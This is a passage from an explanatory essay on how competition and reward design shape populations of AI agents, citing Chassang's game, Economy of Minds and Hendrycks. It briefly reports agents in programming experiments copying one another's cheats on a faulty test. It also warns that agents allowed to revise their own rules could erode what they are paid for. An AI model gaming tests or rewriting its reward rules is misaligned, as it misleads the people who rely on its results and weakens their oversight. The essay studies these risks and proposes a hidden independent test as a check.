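so the real cost of sharing is s(1 − r). In Chassang's game r is 0. If r were 0.8, sharing half the beer would cost a farm only 10 per cent of its growth, and the long-run share of norm enforcers among ten farms would rise from 0.2 to 28 per cent. If r were above 1, sharing would pay for itself and selfish farms would be the ones to lose ground. In *Economy of Minds*, each new agent receives some starting money, but after that the only money from outside the population is the reward for work on the tasks,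 so useful agents prosper without needing any norm.

An agent will serve people reliably under competition if it gains from the people it serves, which is the same kind of private benefit the daisies get. The payment has to go to the agents that earned it, because paying all agents equally would help selfish agents as much as those that serve people.

Today's commercial agents are in a similar position, since companies keep running those that bring in revenue. Hendrycks doubts this will last, because advanced AIs may eventually get more from one another than from people. His doubt concerns r, which people can influence as long as they control something agents need, such as electricity, computing capacity or legal permission to operate.

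A designed reward also passes the designer's mistakes on to the population. In the programming experiments, the agents that copied one another's cheats were responding to a faulty test that honest code could not pass. An economy that paid for passing such a test would enrich the agents that cheated and bankrupt the honest ones, even with no central controller and an efficient division of labour. Even a test that perfectly measured what the customer wanted would not protect anyone else. A market that rewarded persuasive advertising would select for persuasion whether or not the claims were true.

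Rules that let order emerge can therefore serve people well, but they do so by making agents' survival depend on serving a human purpose. Undesigned regulation has no such condition and protects whatever the agents happen to need. Systems can also move from one kind to the other. According to John, one member of the *Economy of Minds* team hopes to build "institutions of minds", in which agents would evaluate the rules and propose changes. Agents might well find better auctions that way, but if they could also change what earns money, gradual revision could weaken the rules as it weakened the farms' constitutions. Researchers could check for this by letting agents revise the rules while measuring the benefit to people with a separate test that the agents can neither see nor change.
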